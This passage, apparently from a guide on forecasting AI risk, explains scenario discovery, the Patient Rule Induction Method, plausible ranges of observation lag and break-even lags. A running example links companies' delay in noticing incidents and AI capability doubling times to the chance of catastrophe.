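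### Finding the combinations that fail

Sobol analysis shows which inputs matter, but officials may want to know which combinations of them lead to an unacceptable result. *Scenario discovery* finds these by running a model with many combinations, marking the ones that fail a chosen test, and looking for a simple description of the failures. The Uncertain Futures methods guide *Scenario discovery* judges such a description by its *coverage* (the share of all failures it includes), *density* (the share of the cases it includes that fail), and *interpretability* (how easy it is to understand).

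For example, combining a fixed delay of 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 months with a doubling time of 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 months gives 30 cases. In 14 of them, the chance of catastrophe before action works is more than 5%.

| Description of the failures | Cases included | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of 12 months or more | 15 | 13 | 93% | 87% |
| Lag of 12 months or more, and doubling time of 8 months or less | 9 | 9 | 64% | 100% |

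The first description is better for a general warning because it misses only one failure, the case with a 9-month lag and a 4-month doubling time. The second is better if officials want to be sure that every case they prepare for is dangerous.

With more inputs, nobody could find good descriptions by eye. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box around all the cases and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge to concentrate failures in what remains. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains that a setting controls how much data each trim removes. Small trims are usually better, but they can cut off the end of a range that should have stayed whole. Users can test a box by repeating the search on random subsets of the runs and seeing whether the box reappears.

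Scenario discovery doesn't require forecasters to estimate how likely each combination is, which is useful because the evidence on lag and noise is thin. However, coverage and density depend on which cases the forecaster chose to run. Adding a hundred cases with very long lags would change both figures, even if the facts about AI stayed the same.

### Ranges and break-even lags

A forecast should report results across the plausible range of lags instead of giving one number. The US Government Accountability Office's *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* advises that raising and lowering an input by an arbitrary percentage is not a valid test, and that the sources of variation should be documented. The evidence covered earlier supports a range of about 1 to 12 months for companies' lags. In the running example, this range gives a chance of catastrophe from 1.9% to 12.2% across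 both forms of delay and both doubling times. Extending the range to the guessed upper limit of 24 months raises the top figure to 65%. The forecast should therefore tell readers that the upper end depends almost entirely on a judgement about the longest plausible lag.

Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers faced with such wide ranges may be tempted to narrow the uncertainty in their inputs until the result looks more useful, and recommend checking for this. Averages can also hide bad outcomes. Gugole and colleagues suggest calling a strategy robust only if the 95th percentile of the results stays below a critical level. With 7-month doubling, a 12-month stock and a typical lasting error of a factor of two, the average chance of catastrophe is 4.9%, just within a 5% limit. But the 95th percentile is 12%, so the strategy fails Gugole and colleagues' test.

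A *break-even lag* is the observation lag at which a conclusion changes. A forecaster finds it by setting the chance of catastrophe to the highest acceptable level and solving for the lag. With a limit of 5%, the running example gives these results.

| Doubling time | Form of the delay | Break-even lag, no lasting error | Break-even lag, typical error of a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | stock | 18.2 months | 12.4 months |
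| 7 months | fixed | 10.4 months | 8.1 months |
| 4 months | stock | 12.4 months | 8.7 months |
| 4 months | fixed | 6.6 months | 5.3 months |

With 7-month doubling and a stock, the risk stays below 5% for every lag from 1 to 12 months, even with the lasting error. With a fixed delay instead of a stock, the conclusion depends on where in that range the true lag lies. Readers who disagree with the forecaster about the lag can use this table instead of rerunning the model.

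Break-even values are also useful for other inputs. METR found that slow automation alone would move its forecast past 2036 only if AI systems had to become more than 37 times as efficient to raise the automated share of research from 50% to 73%. Strongly diminishing returns to research would not move the forecast past 2036 by themselves. Two moderately unfavourable values can together change a conclusion that neither would change alone, so forecasters should also look for break-even combinations.

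In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that decision-makers set explicit, observable triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help. A break-even lag could provide another trigger. If a policy is acceptable only with an observation lag below 10 months, and an investigation finds that a company took a year to notice a serious incident, officials should reconsider the policy without waiting for the next forecast.
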